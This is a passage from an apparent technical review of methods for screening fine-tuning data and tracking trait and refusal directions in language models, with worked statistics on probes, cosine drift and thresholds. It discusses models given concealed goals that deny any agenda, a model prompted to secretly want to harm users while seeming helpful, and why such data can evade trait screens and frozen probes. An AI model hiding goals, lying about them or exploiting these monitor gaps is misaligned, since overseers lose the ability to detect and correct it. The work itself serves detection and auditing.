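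The instructed data are also the closest published analogue to data for a hidden objective. In both cases, a model writes answers under a secret instruction, and researchers then train on those answers without the instruction. The analogy is imperfect because the instructed data involve a false belief about a referendum rather than a goal.

### Whole datasets and single examples

Averaging over a dataset can hide a small number of bad examples. Suppose 5% of 1,000 examples shift a projection by 4 units, the rest shift it by none, and ordinary differences in wording make each score vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The bad examples raise the dataset mean by 0.2. This shift is statistically clear, since the mean is uncertain by only about 0.04, but it is hard to interpret because a harmless dataset in a slightly blunter style could have the same mean. Individual scores are much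 more informative here. A cut-off of 3 would flag about 42 of the 50 bad examples and only about one of the 950 good ones.

If every example instead shifts the projection by 0.2, the dataset mean is the same but the individual scores are nearly useless. The same cut-off would flag about three examples in 1,000, and they would be no worse than the others. Researchers should therefore check both the mean and the distribution of scores, since training data for a hidden objective could contain a few blunt denials among thousands of ordinary answers or a slight slant in every answer.

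Changing 5% of the training data can be enough to teach a model a trait. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a supervised dataset and wrote new answer pairs for 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset. After training on both datasets, Llama-3.1-8B showed the planted traits, which included overconfidence and conflict avoidance.

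With preference data, it makes more sense to compare the preferred answer with the rejected one than with the model's own answer, because DPO trains the model on the difference between preferred and rejected answers. Bhalla and colleagues test which features of a sparse autoencoder differ reliably between the two. This avoids choosing the traits in advance, though someone still has to decide which of the resulting features matter. Their pipeline helped them find that training on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, makes a model easier to jailbreak, meaning that users can more easily get around its safeguards.

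A language model can also screen a dataset by reading it as text. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5 agent search datasets of 1,000 examples for corrupting patterns. A second step rated how coherently each dataset pushed towards a given failure, such as deception, and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often the failure follows fine-tuning and how often the target model already shows it.

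The forecaster reached an AUC of 0.80 on new datasets and stronger models than those used to fit it. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The forecaster doesn't need access to activations, but it was not compared with trait directions, so we don't know which is better.

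Removing individual examples worked less well than forecasting the effects of whole datasets. Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to help a classifier drop suspect examples from UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary chats. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment. In an audit based on open-ended conversations, GPT-4.1's misalignment score rose by 0.09 with this filtering and by 0.13 without it, but the error bars overlapped. They suggest the filtering may have worked less well because it acts on single examples, while the forecasts are for whole datasets.

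### Traits carried by unrelated-looking data

Some training data pass on a trait without mentioning it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a model that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers, and the copy starts to favour owls. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that models also picked up animal preferences from all eight new kinds of training task it tested, including reasoning about common-sense questions.

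Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to something close to a trait direction. They computed a teacher vector, the average difference between the original model's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal. After fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers, they measured how the student's activations differed, on average, from the original model's. This difference vector pointed in a similar direction to the teacher vector. When students were trained on a neutral teacher's numbers instead, the cosine similarity between their difference vectors and the teacher vector was only about 0.1. Resetting the student's activations along its learned direction to their original values removed over half of the trait's effect on behaviour.

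Steering the original model also predicted which traits would transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers steered the model with the teacher vector and counted how often it named the animal as its favourite. The more often it did, the more strongly students tended to acquire the preference (a rank correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B). The four preferences that steering could not induce did not transfer.

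Steering with the teacher vector also made the original model better at predicting the numbers the teacher had written. This suggests another screen, which adds a trait direction to the original model's activations and checks whether the training answers become more probable. It could detect a trace too faint to show up in a projection, provided the same model wrote the data. When Blank and colleagues tried directions from OLMo on numbers written by Qwen, the predictions got worse.

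These results matter for the hidden-objective models that Cooney and colleagues made by using LoRA to train the original model on its own prompted answers. Blank and colleagues found subliminal transfer under the same conditions, but not under full fine-tuning. The answers could therefore carry traces of the secret instruction that no human reader would notice. This is an inference, and GPT-5.5's corrections to the answers may have removed some of the traces.

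Transferring a hidden trait can also strengthen related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that they spread to similar colours in clusters. Sometimes the preference for a related colour rose more than the preference the teacher model had. If character traits behave the same way, a screen for deceit should include directions for related traits such as manipulativeness and flattery.

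Another approach is to imitate the effect of training without doing it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran the original model over a dataset, averaged its activations at the last token of each example, and added a multiple of that average while the model answered test questions. The data were answers that people and language models had already filtered to remove any mention of the target. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite, in per cent:

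| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The method predicted the change closely for pandas and the UK, badly underestimated it for Reagan, and got its direction wrong for New York. These are the best results over a range of steering strengths, but someone screening new data would not know which strength to choose. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested only datasets made up entirely of biased examples, so the method might miss a bias confined to 5% of the data.

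Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used the gradient, the direction in which training would first move the weights, to calculate whether that first step would make misaligned answers more probable, relative to aligned answers, on unrelated questions. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this calculation predicted which questions' answers would shift most during 375 training steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

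However, much of this prediction reflected how easily the answers to each question shift under any training. A first training step on harmless chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did. A more informative comparison used the same code with two framings. The insecure version pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the educational version did on 69% of prompt groups. Like trait projections, the method works better for comparing closely matched datasets than for setting a general threshold.

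### Concealed goals in a helpful voice

Data that teach a concealed goal could score near zero on every trait direction. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have published a trait screen of such data. If a user asks for a foie gras recipe, the original model would give one in a friendly tone, while the animal-welfare assistant gives a friendly recipe for another dish. The responses differ in ingredients but hardly at all in character, so the difference between their activations should be nearly orthogonal to the directions for malice, sycophancy and most other traits.

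The denials are even harder to detect. Suppose a user opens a conversation by asking whether the assistant has any agenda of its own, and the training answer is "No, I don't." The original model might well give the same answer truthfully, since the denial becomes a lie only after training has given the model a goal to hide. If the two answers are identical, the projection difference is zero, because the same model processes the same text both times and produces the same activations.

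When a denial comes straight after a switched recipe, the original model has more evidence of dishonesty, because the assistant's omission is visible in the conversation. This may raise the dishonesty score, but the trivia questions in the training data would dilute the increase in the dataset mean.

A score near zero is poor evidence that a dataset is safe, but it can still help test whether trait directions are stable. If the training data score zero on malice but the fine-tuned model's malice projection rises, either the data contained something the screen could not detect or the training changed how the model represents text. Researchers can narrow down the cause by checking whether the projection also rises after harmless fine-tuning and by measuring it at intervals during training.

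### Scoring text by its likelihood under a persona

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, developed a screen that needs no trait direction. It places a short description of an assistant, the persona header, above a conversation and uses a base model to calculate how probable the assistant's answer is. Comparing two descriptions A and B gives a score for an answer x to a question q:

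Λ(x) = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q)

A positive score means the answer is more probable under description A. One answer usually provides little evidence, so Amram adds up the scores for answers to several questions.

In the main test, Amram gave Olmo-3-7B-Instruct a system prompt saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed answers containing words like "harm" or "secret", and used a language model to remove any that seemed harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's. The base version of Olmo then scored the remaining answers under two headers, one describing a secretly harmful assistant and the other neutral.

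Using 30 answers at a time, the method distinguished the secretly harmful model from one without a system prompt with an AUC of 0.94. When Amram showed the same answers to GPT-4.1 and asked which of the two system prompts had produced them, it scored 0.48, and the model that wrote the answers scored 0.36. The base model could also distinguish a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish to become the user's closest friend (0.88), so it was detecting more than the presence of a secret.

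The differences in individual answers are small. Asked about a student who does little work on a group assignment, both versions of the model recommended a polite conversation. Amram compared each answer's probability under the harmful header with its probability under the friendly one. The secretly harmful version's answer scored +0.7, meaning it was about twice as probable under the harmful header. The secretly friendly version's answer scored −1.4, meaning it was about four times as probable under the friendly header. When the two versions wrote number sequences instead of advice, the base model could not distinguish between them (0.52).

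This result is more relevant to hidden objectives than most other evidence on screening, because it concerns answers that an ordinary reader would find harmless. However, the intention came from a system prompt rather than fine-tuning, so the result is most applicable to training data from a model that had the hidden goal in its prompt, as in Cooney and colleagues' work. Data from other sources, such as human writers, may contain no comparable trace.

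Using the method on a real dataset would also require a baseline, because some answers are more probable under one header regardless of who wrote them. The original model's own answers to the same prompts could serve as that baseline, as they do for the projection difference. The auditor would still have to write a header that describes the goal. Writing a paragraph about an assistant that secretly promotes animal welfare is much quicker than extracting a new trait direction, so an auditor could try hundreds of possible goals, but would need to allow for the false alarms that so many comparisons would produce.

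## Comparing the direction before and after by cosine similarity

Once a model has been through fine-tuning, researchers can extract the trait direction from it again and measure how far the new direction has turned from the old one. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the direction from the original model and b is the re-extracted direction. If a is (3, 4) and b is (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The formula divides out the lengths, so a re-extracted direction of (0.4, 0.3) would also score 0.96, even though the averages for malicious and harmless answers would be ten times closer together. It therefore makes sense to report the ratio of the lengths as well.

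On its own, a cosine of 0.70 could reflect a large change or no change at all. To interpret it, we need to know the cosine between unrelated directions and the cosine between two extractions of the same trait direction from the same model.

### Chance and repeat extraction

The squared cosines between any direction and the d perpendicular axes of a space add up to 1. For a random direction, the average squared cosine with any one axis is 1/d, so the typical cosine is about 1/√d. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.10 is well above chance.

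*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) studies the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The cosine between the refusal directions of Llama and Qwen models was about −0.05. The paper gives a chance level of about 0.022 for models with one to two billion parameters, which matches 1/√2,048. There is no reason to expect separately trained networks to use their axes in the same way, so the cosine is only meaningful between a model and its descendants.

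The 1/√d figure underestimates the chance level if activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose nearly all the variation is spread evenly over 50 of the 4,096 dimensions. Two directions extracted from pure noise would then typically have a cosine of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Researchers can measure the chance level by randomly assigning each model's answers to the two groups, computing a direction from each model, taking the cosine between the two directions, and repeating this many times.

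Sampling noise keeps the cosine between two extractions from the same model below 1. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests and recomputed their refusal directions on resampled sets of prompts. The cosines stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8. A before-and-after cosine of 0.75 would therefore suggest a real change in Llama, but not in those layers of Qwen.

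Resampling makes a direction look slightly more repeatable than it is, because every resample draws on the same prompts. In the earlier example with 100 answers per group, two independent extractions had an expected cosine of 0.76, while two resamples of one set of answers would have about 0.80. If many of the original questions are about money, every direction extracted from them will partly reflect that topic, and resampling will not reveal this. A proper repeat therefore uses new questions and newly worded system prompts.

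### Correcting for noise

The repeat cosines can be used to estimate what the before-and-after cosine would be without sampling noise. Let u and w be the true directions in the original and fine-tuned models, and let e and f be the sampling errors:

a = u + e,  b = w + f

As in the earlier example, the errors are nearly perpendicular to everything else, so they add almost nothing to the dot product, and a · b ≈ u · w. But they do make the measured vectors longer, because |a|² ≈ |u|² + |e|². The observed cosine is therefore too small:

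cos(a, b) ≈ cos(u, w) × (|u| / |a|) × (|w| / |b|)

A second extraction from the original model has the same u but a new error, so its expected cosine with the first is R₁ = |u|² / |a|². The fine-tuned model's repeat cosine is likewise R₂ = |w|² / |b|². Substituting these gives the correction:

cos(u, w) ≈ cos(a, b) / √(R₁ R₂)

If the repeat cosines are 0.90 and 0.85, the denominator is √(0.90 × 0.85), or about 0.87. This is also the cosine we would expect to observe if the direction had not changed. An observed cosine of 0.70 is corrected to 0.70/0.87, or about 0.80. Psychologists use the same correction when they compare scores from two imperfect tests.

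The correction assumes that the errors in the two models are independent. If both extractions use the same questions, they share the quirks of those questions, and the corrected value will be too high. The correction also removes only random error. A systematic difference between the two groups, such as in answer length, affects an extraction and its repeat alike.

The repeats also need to be the same size as the extractions being compared. Researchers can instead split one set of answers in half and compare the halves, but each half is noisier than the full set, which lowers the cosine. The formula 2r/(1 + r) converts a half-sample cosine r to the full-sample value, so 0.76 becomes 0.86.

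When the repeat cosines are low, the correction magnifies small differences. If the repeat cosine is 0.30 in both models, an observed cosine of 0.20 becomes 0.67 and one of 0.30 becomes 1.00. Collecting more answers is better than relying on a correction this large. Corrected values can also be slightly above 1 by chance, and researchers should report them with an error range instead of rounding them down to 1.

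Even an accurate cosine similarity needs to be compared with the controls described earlier. If the corrected value is 0.80 for a model with a hidden objective and 0.81 for a model with a harmless fine-tune, there is no sign that the hidden objective moved the direction.

### How far fine-tuning moves the refusal direction

The most detailed measurements of drift are for refusal. Refusal is a behaviour rather than a character trait, but researchers extract its direction in much the same way. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues, using rank-8 LoRA for 10 epochs. At several checkpoints they re-extracted the refusal direction at every layer and calculated its cosine similarity with the original.

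The direction drifted throughout training in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers but also large in the deep layers. A study that checked only an early layer could miss most of the change.

To test whether this drift makes models less safe, Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty for changing the training examples' projections along the original refusal direction. This kept the re-extracted direction closer to the original. The table shows the percentage of attacks, including jailbreaks, that the models failed to refuse:

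| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty in early epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 28.8 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

Du, Fan and colleagues conclude that drift is one cause of the loss of safety. But the penalty acts on projections rather than the angle, so it may help by keeping the activations in place even if the direction's rotation doesn't matter.

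Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found a case where the refusal direction rotated more in the model that gave fewer harmful answers. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, and mixed in 500 safety examples. After training on the written answers in those examples, Mistral's rate of harmful compliance was on average 51.1 percentage points below the original model's. Training Mistral to match the original model's output scores on the same examples reduced the rate by only 5.4 points but preserved the refusal direction better. The model trained on written answers had not simply become safer, because it also refused far more harmless requests. Cosine similarity alone would not have shown either change in behavior.

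Han and Takahashi measured the refusal direction at one middle layer in each of 20 publicly released models. Its cosine similarity with the corresponding chat model's direction ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. The four lowest values (0.18 to 0.41) probably come from models that were not fine-tuned from that chat model, so they don't measure how fine-tuning changed its direction. One is the Llama 3.2 1B base model, from which the chat model was itself trained. Its weights differ from the chat model's by 18.3% at the measured layer. Two of the other three also differ by exactly 18.3%, while the remaining Llama models of that size differ by less than 4%. Those two very likely started from the base model and never had the chat model's refusal direction. The fourth, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, also shows an unusually large change in its weights.

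Of the other 16 models, 13 had cosines of 0.86 or more. The exceptions were two models trained to stop refusing (0.57 and 0.77) and one whose reinforcement learning included penalties related to refusal (0.71). This suggests that fine-tuning on other tasks usually changes the refusal direction only slightly at a middle layer, while training aimed at refusal can change it substantially. If trait directions behave similarly, a hidden objective would change the dishonesty direction only if the training changed how the model handles dishonesty.

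Cosine similarity was a poor predictor of overall performance. Across the 12 smaller models, its rank correlation with the drop in a combined score for safety, over-refusal and general ability was only −0.23. One programming model had a cosine of 0.97 but lost 13.8 points on that score.

Turning a base model into a chat model is a more drastic change. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a very low cosine between the refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B and its chat versions. The models' truthfulness directions, which separate true statements from false ones, were highly similar. A base model already learns a great deal about truth from its training text, while refusing requests is mostly a behavior of chat models. Base models also already represent traits such as malice, so the directions for these traits may be more stable than the refusal direction. But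 a direction for whether a statement is true differs from one for whether the assistant is lying, so finding that the first is stable does not guarantee that the second is too.

The training method also affects where a direction ends up. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to teach their base models to refuse: imitating answers, imitating answers with written reasoning, and preference training. In all three model families, the refusal directions moved away from the base model's and from each other. The directions in the reasoning-trained models were furthest from the others. This is another reason to match the control's training method.

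### The same trait under different personas

A trait direction can change even when the weights do not. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, re-extracted trait directions under system prompts that gave the model different personas. The direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, varied with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits. They also corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and how steering affected behaviour. The paper therefore warns that directions taken from the default assistant may become less reliable as a model moves away from that persona.

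This complicates the before-and-after comparison, because fine-tuning often changes a model's default persona. If the animal-welfare assistant's dishonesty direction has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the original, the training may have changed how the network represents dishonesty. It may also be that the network still represents dishonesty the same way, and that the original model would have had the new direction too if it had been playing the same assistant.

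Putting the hidden goal in the original model's system prompt can help separate these explanations. Researchers would extract the dishonesty direction from the original model as it is, the original model with the goal in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model's direction had a corrected cosine of 0.70 with the default direction but 0.95 with the prompted one, the persona would explain most of the shift. If both cosines were 0.70, the fine-tuning would have had an effect that the prompt does not. This proposed test would work only if the prompted model keeps to its role while also following the instructions to act honestly or dishonestly.

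No published study appears to report cosines between trait directions from before and after fine-tuning that installs a hidden objective. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares persona directions with a feature found in a fine-tuned model (cosines of about 0.17), but that model gives openly risky financial advice and has no hidden objective. The persona results are therefore some of the most relevant evidence, though prompting a persona may affect activations differently from training one in.

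Some directions may be less sensitive to persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. The resulting preference vector tracked the models' choices even when prompts and situations changed what they preferred. A hidden objective is arguably more like a preference than a character trait, so a preference direction is worth including in the comparison.

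### Making the two extractions comparable

Base models usually need a different prompt format from chat models, such as the character descriptions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used. If the original is a base model and the fine-tuned one is a chat model, the cosine reflects both the training and the change of format. Extracting the chat model's direction in both formats shows how much the format alone matters. Researchers can then compare the original and fine-tuned models' directions in the base model's format, which a chat model can usually handle.

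The direction can also change because the fine-tuned model writes different answers, such as subtler evil ones, even if both models represent any given text identically. To rule this out, researchers can run both models over the same fixed set of answers and extract a direction from each. If the cosine similarity is high on the fixed answers but low on each model's own answers, the change is mainly in what the model writes.

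The layer and token position have to match as well. Han and Takahashi found that changing the layer, or the number of final tokens they averaged over, shifted the cosine by about 0.5 for several models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado avoided this problem by fixing both for each model before comparing checkpoints. Du, Li and colleagues searched all layers and positions for the most effective refusal direction. If that search selected a different layer or position in the base and chat models, that would explain some of the low cosine between their directions.

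Measuring the cosine at one fixed layer can miss changes made in later layers. One model in Han and Takahashi's collection had a LoRA addition only in layers 48 to 63, but they measured its refusal direction at layer 28. The cosine was 1.00 because nothing up to that layer had changed. Reporting the cosine at every layer avoids this mistake and prevents researchers from choosing the layer that best suits their conclusion.

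A single cosine can also exaggerate change when a trait occupies more than one dimension. Suppose malice combines cruelty and callousness, each with its own axis. If the original model's evil answers are mostly cruel and the fine-tuned model's are mostly callous, the extracted directions might be (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their cosine is 0.6, although both models still represent malice in the same plane. For this reason, *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses principal angles to compare whole subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each further angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. In the malice example, both principal angles are zero. *RefusalGuard* separately measures whether activations have moved away from the original subspace, which can happen even if the subspace has not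 changed.

Directions for different traits can be similar because they share a component. *Who's asking?* (2024) trained steering vectors for various personas to make a model answer "Yes" or "No". The "Yes" vectors were more similar to each other than the "No" vectors were, regardless of the personas they represented. In one layer, the vector for a selfish persona had a cosine of 0.88 with a vector for refusal. A before-and-after cosine of 0.88 therefore doesn't prove that a direction has kept its meaning.

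For character traits, the shared component might be distance from the default assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted directions for 240 traits and looked for the main ways they vary. The leading dimension of its persona space runs between the default assistant and other characters. Directions for malice and melodrama could both point away from the assistant and so resemble each other.

Suppose the malice direction has a part of length 8 that it shares with other trait directions and a perpendicular part of length 6 that is specific to malice, so its total length is 10. If fine-tuning keeps the shared part but replaces the specific part with an unrelated perpendicular part of the same length, the cosine is still 8²/10² = 0.64. To detect this, researchers can compare the old malice direction with the new directions for other traits. If the old malice direction is almost as similar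 to the new melodrama direction as to the new malice direction, most of the similarity comes from the shared part. They can also remove the shared part from both malice directions and recalculate the cosine, which here would give 0.

*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) computes a "personality vector" by subtracting the original model's weights from those of a version fine-tuned to have a personality trait. The cosine similarity between two such vectors would compare changes in weights, not trait directions in activation space.

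Readers can also confuse the similarity of trait directions with the similarity of whole activations, or hidden states. Whole activations can be almost identical even when the trait directions are perpendicular. Suppose answers without malice average (100, 0, 0) in both models, while answers with malice average (100, 10, 0) in the original and (100, 0, 10) in the fine-tuned model. The cosine between the two malicious averages is 0.99, because the large first number dominates both. Subtracting each model's average without malice from its average with malice gives the trait directions (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), which have a cosine of 0.

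Real models show a similar mismatch between layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared persona directions across layers in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and did the same for average hidden states. The persona directions and the hidden states changed sharply at different layers. In Llama, the hidden states did not change markedly at the layers where the persona directions shifted most.

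## Reading the fine-tuned model with the old direction

The angle between an old trait direction and a new one doesn't show whether the old one still works, so researchers also have to test the old direction, unchanged, on the fine-tuned model. In studies so far, old directions have mostly still ranked cases correctly, but their readings have often drifted so far that the old alarm thresholds fail. Much of this evidence comes from probes for harmful requests rather than character traits.

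### Frozen and refitted probes

A linear probe turns an activation x into a score:

s = w · x + b

Here w is a direction and b is an offset that places the cut-off at zero. A trait direction with a cut-off on its projection is a simple probe where w is the difference between two averages. Logistic regression, a common alternative, adjusts w and b until the scores fit labelled examples as well as possible.

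A frozen probe keeps the w and b that it had in the original model, so it tests whether the old readout still holds. A refitted probe uses new values calculated from the fine-tuned model's activations on the same labelled examples, so it tests only whether the information is present in some linear form. Its success is therefore no evidence that the old direction is still valid. In the toy example, model B's frozen projection was zero for every answer, but a refitted probe would have separated the answers perfectly because malice had moved to the other axis. Refitting is useful mainly when the frozen probe fails, because it helps show whether the distinction is gone or has moved to another direction.

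Real cases can involve both lost information and rotation. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The paper points out that this drop can't be divided into 0.072 from lost information and 0.078 from rotation. A refitted probe may, for example, use cues that the original probe ignored, which would hide some of the lost information.

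Researchers have to freeze the preprocessing too. Many probes first subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If researchers recalculate those means on the fine-tuned model, they remove any constant offset that fine-tuning added, which recalibrates the probe without their noticing.

The labelled examples should be the same stored text for both models, as when comparing directions. If each model generated its own examples, milder evil answers from the fine-tuned model would lower the separation even if the direction were intact.

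### Ranking, threshold and average level

A frozen direction can rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates a judge's sensitivity (how well it tells signal from noise) from its criterion (its tendency to give one answer rather than the other). Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses it to compare what language models represent with what they answer. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

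d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / σ

For a trait probe, m₁ is the average score of text that shows the trait, m₀ is the average score of text that does not, and σ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. Retention compares this separation before and after training, using the same frozen probe:

retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original model

Suppose a malice probe gives harmless answers an average score of 0 and malicious answers an average of 4, with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm threshold is 2. The table shows what three possible effects of fine-tuning would do to the probe.

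| Case | Mean, harmless | Mean, malicious | Retention | AUC | Malicious answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.998 | 2% | 2% |
| Every score falls by 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.998 | 50% | 0% |
| Every score rises by 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.998 | 0% | 50% |
| The gap halves | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |

The old threshold misses half of the malicious answers whether every score falls or the gap halves, but only the halved gap makes malicious answers harder to separate from the rest. The average projection on ordinary prompts is even harder to interpret. From that average alone, without labelled text for comparison, researchers can't distinguish a uniform rise of 2 from a model whose ordinary answers have become more malicious.

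The AUC, which measures only ranking, follows from d′ if both groups of scores have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. The difference between a random malicious score and a random harmless one then averages d′σ and has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the chance that it is positive is

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The AUC hardly moves when the groups start far apart. Halving d′ from 8 to 4 lowers it only from 1.000 to 0.998, so for a very accurate probe, retention is the more sensitive measure.

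Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from its larger R1 model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out prompts from the set used for training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on independent prompts.

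On the four reasoning models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that refitted probes achieved in the same model, which was 6 to 16 percentage points more than predicted from their rotation angles. The prediction assumes that each class of prompts forms a round cloud of the same size. A frozen probe would then keep a share cos θ of the separation after a rotation of θ, or 87% after 30 degrees. A probe's score depends only on movement along its own direction w, so some of the rotation probably had no effect on it.

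This share differs from retention because it compares the frozen probe with the refitted probe. In the Llama family, the frozen probe's AUC was 0.908 on the base model and 0.897 on the reasoning model, a retention of about 0.95. The share was lower, at 88%, because the reasoning model separates the prompts better than the base model does, and a refitted probe could reach an AUC of 0.930.

Tsatsos did not test behaviour, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, after which the models refused almost nothing. Probes trained on the original models and then frozen still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUC between 0.750 and 0.995 across 72 measurements. But in 49 of the 72, the old threshold classified at most 60% of requests correctly. The further the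 scores had moved, the less accurate the threshold was (a rank correlation of −0.80).

Lee and colleagues then reset the threshold using only harmless requests, so they needed no new harmful examples. Accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97 on tests with 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests, where labeling every request harmful would give an accuracy of 0.67. Harmless requests are enough to set the false-alarm rate, but not to measure how the scores of harmful requests have shifted.

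The surviving ranking is also weak evidence about safety training, because the base models, which never had any, separated the same requests almost as well (0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for their chat versions). A trait direction could likewise keep separating malicious text from harmless text because the network learned the difference in pretraining, regardless of how fine-tuning changed the assistant.

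### Which token to read

The strongest evidence that position matters comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tested frozen probes on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The training data were five ordinary datasets, three of general or coding instructions, one of school mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. Most of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,600 examples, with three seeds for each dataset, and 18 had full fine-tuning.

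Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on mathematics, but after fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset it began to list the steps. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if a model's rate of complying with harmful requests was at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's. Of the 138 models, 84 met this threshold, and the other 54 showed the effects of fine-tuning without weakened refusal.

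After the user's request, the chat template adds a few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens. Cao and colleagues fitted one set of probes at the last token of the request and another at the last token of the template, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and their standardisation and tested them on 288 new requests of each kind.

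The old probes worked in every fine-tuned model at the request's last token. Retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13 and the AUC never fell below 0.9987, even though one of the models complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In models with weakened refusal, the activations had typically moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but this movement did not reduce the separation along the probe's direction.

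At the template's last token, median retention was 0.87 in models that had kept their refusals and 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened. In the weakened group, the old threshold flagged no harmless requests, but at that token it missed a median of 39% of harmful ones, compared with at most 3% at the request.

The definition of d′ shows where the 0.38 comes from. In the weakened models, the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size, while the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing one by the other gives

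0.53 / 1.30 ≈ 0.41

which is close to the measured 0.38. An exact match isn't expected, because each figure is a separate median over the models. The spread grew because some harmful requests moved much further towards the harmless side than others. The AUC was still at least 0.981, so a study that reported only ranking would have missed most of this change.

Several other probes gave a similar picture. The table shows median retention in the models whose refusals weakened and in those that kept them.

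| Probe | Request, weakened | Request, kept | Template, weakened | Template, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen logistic regression | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Frozen difference of means | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Refitted logistic regression | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen, for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

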